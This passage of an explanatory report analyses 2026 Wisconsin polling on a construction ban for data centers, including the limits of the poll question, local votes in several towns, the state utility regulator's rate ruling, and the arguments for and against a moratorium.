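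The published percentages imply that between 58% and 86% of voters who said the costs were greater also favored a ban. The exact share is unknown because the percentages don't show how many people gave both answers. It would be 86% if everyone who favored a ban also said the costs were greater. It would be 58%, or 45% of all voters, if everyone who did not say the costs were greater favored a ban. The true share is probably near the top of this range, because few people who think data centers are worth their costs would want to ban them. Among Republicans who said the costs were greater, the range is much wider, from 27% to 83%.

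A majority of voters statewide clearly favored a ban. It is less certain that a majority of Republicans did, since their 53% support has a margin of error of at least six points. The Marquette Law School Poll described them as "almost evenly split".

#### What the answer doesn't include

A ban of "at least a year" could last 12 months, five years or forever. People who want data centers kept out of Wisconsin permanently and people who want a short pause to write better rules would both favor it, so the 67% can't show how many would support a permanent ban. The WisBusiness headline uses the phrase "one-year ban", which omits "at least".

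The question also doesn't specify which government would impose the ban or whether it would apply to sites already under construction. Unlike refusing new applications, stopping work on Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant would put thousands of construction workers out of a job. Some respondents who favored a ban might change their answer if the interviewer mentioned those job losses.

Marquette also didn't offer the option of allowing data centers under certain conditions. A person who would accept data centers that paid all their own costs had to choose between a ban and no ban. ARI's national survey did offer such a position, and it was the most popular answer. The two results are compatible, because someone with no other option might see a pause as the best way to get stricter rules.

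Marquette could separate these groups by asking people to choose among four policies: a permanent ban, a pause until the state has new rules, construction under stricter rules without a pause, and construction under current rules. Until a pollster asks something similar in Wisconsin, the August result can show that two-thirds of voters favored stopping construction for a year or longer, but not what they wanted afterward. A single result also can't show whether support for a ban was rising.

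### Local votes and decisions

People voting on a local project don't have to weigh data centers against inflation or abortion, or vote against their party. Martinez saw MAGA shirts and rainbow pins in the same angry crowd at the Wisconsin Rapids planning commission on August 10. People who would likely support different candidates for governor could make the same demand of eight local officials.

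Voters in Wrightstown, near Green Bay, "overwhelmingly rejected" data center development in 2026, according to *Big Tech wants Wisconsin land for data centers* (Keeping, 2026). This is an opinion essay that supports the winning side, so anyone relying on the result should get the ballot wording, turnout and margin from the official canvass. Those details could change the result's meaning a good deal. Voters may have rejected one rezoning request rather than all data centers, or the vote may have been advisory, leaving the decision with local officials.

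Turnout matters when comparing a local ballot with a poll. If 30% of registered voters take part and 75% of those reject a data center, only 22.5% of registered voters have voted against it. The 75% result could still reflect local opinion accurately, but it could also overstate opposition, because opponents usually have the stronger motive to vote. The Marquette poll tries to represent all registered voters, including the many who would skip a local election.

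Strong opposition doesn't always prevail. In Port Washington, the Vantage campus went ahead despite the protests, and the campaign to recall the mayor failed. The failed recall isn't good evidence that residents supported the project, because some people who disliked the data center may have liked the mayor or thought a recall was the wrong response to a policy dispute.

Opponents had more success in Caledonia, DeForest, Menomonie and Madison. Most of these fights ended without a public vote, because a developer with several possible sites may leave rather than spend years on one where it faces local opposition.

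These cases can't be added up to estimate statewide opinion. Residents organize where a developer has made a proposal and enough people object, so approvals that draw little opposition get less coverage. The poll is also unsuited to predicting a particular local vote, because neighboring towns within a polling region could differ widely.

### What state officials did

The Public Service Commission's April 2026 ruling on We Energies' rates was the strongest state action on data centers in this period. It addressed one of voters' main complaints and came soon after two polls in which about 70% said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits.

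The timing doesn't show that the polls influenced the commission, because We Energies had applied for the special rates seven months before Marquette first asked about data centers. A regulator also has to justify its orders with evidence about costs, and a poll can't measure what a power plant will cost other customers.

The poll alone is a poor guide to whether Wisconsin will repeal its sales tax exemption for data centers or ban their construction statewide. Repeal would require a vote of the legislature and the governor's signature, and a ban would almost certainly require the same. The exemption was still in force in August 2026, when Tiffany was campaigning to repeal it.

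On election night, Jannene reported that Democrats also had a chance to win the legislature and control the whole state government. Democratic control would not guarantee a ban, because the incoming governor had opposed one during the primary, even though Democratic voters favored one by 83% to 17%. Republican voters are split on a ban, and a recent Republican nominee campaigned against subsidies, so repealing the tax exemption might attract more support from both parties than a ban would.

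Officials can more easily disregard the majority because data centers are a low priority for voters. A governor who rejects a policy that 67% favor risks little if hardly any of those supporters will base their vote on it, while companies and unions with billions of dollars of work at stake will notice every decision. This could change if electric bills jump, or if a large project fails and leaves other customers with its costs. Voters who now put inflation first could then see data centers as part of the same problem.

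Politicians seem to have noticed the shift in opinion. When Tiffany praised data centers in January, Marquette's latest published figure was 55%. By the time he promised to repeal the tax breaks, it was about 70%. The order of events suggests that he was responding to public opinion, but he could have learned about it from constituents, a private poll or the disputes in other towns. Port Washington's mayor, Ted Neitzke, commented on the polls more directly than any other official, and he dismissed them.

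### The arguments over a moratorium

Supporters of a moratorium say governments need time to write rules before developers commit them to decades-long projects. Kaitlyn Federwitz, co-founder of a residents' group in Wisconsin Rapids, urged the city to use a moratorium to write "the strongest ordinance that Wisconsin has seen". A town without rules for noise, water reporting or the removal of abandoned buildings is in a weak position once a developer has bought land and applied for permits.

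The We Energies case gives this argument some support at the state level. The commission took 13 months to decide who should pay for new plants, and meanwhile approved $1.5 billion of gas plants to meet data center demand. A pause on new projects during those months could have let regulators settle the terms first. But a one-year ban starting when the utility applied would have expired before the commission ruled. Supporters who want a pause to last until new rules take effect would need to write that condition into the law and accept that the pause could last much longer than a year.

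Opponents of a ban can cite the same history. The commission has now settled the most expensive question about power plants without a ban. If the remaining problems are transmission costs, collateral and tax breaks, the state can address each directly while construction continues.

Opponents also warn that a pause in Wisconsin could lead developers to invest in other states instead. CROWE estimated a $1.2 billion loss over ten years by assuming that half of the pending and paused investment would never come back. A one-year delay would cost far less if the developers waited, because most of the activity would just start later. A company that had already bought land and secured power would have more reason to wait than one still choosing between states.

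A statewide ban would also overrule communities that want a data center, perhaps for the kind of property tax revenue that Mount Pleasant gets from Microsoft. Supporters of a ban can answer that power lines, new power plants and forgone sales tax affect people far outside the town that gets the revenue. That is a good reason for the state to set the terms, but a weaker reason to forbid projects whose owners cover those costs.

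Better terms wouldn't satisfy the many voters who object to AI itself. A Wisconsin moratorium would do little for them unless other states did the same, because companies could train and run the same models elsewhere. It might still set an example for other states, which opponents of a moratorium who see AI as a race with China would consider another drawback.

Marquette's question about a pause covered both new proposals and sites already under construction. The case for a pause is strongest for new proposals in places that have no rules yet, where little money has been spent and a town could finish an ordinance within a year. Stopping work at sites already under construction, where the case is weakest, would impose large costs on workers and leave the state with half-finished buildings.
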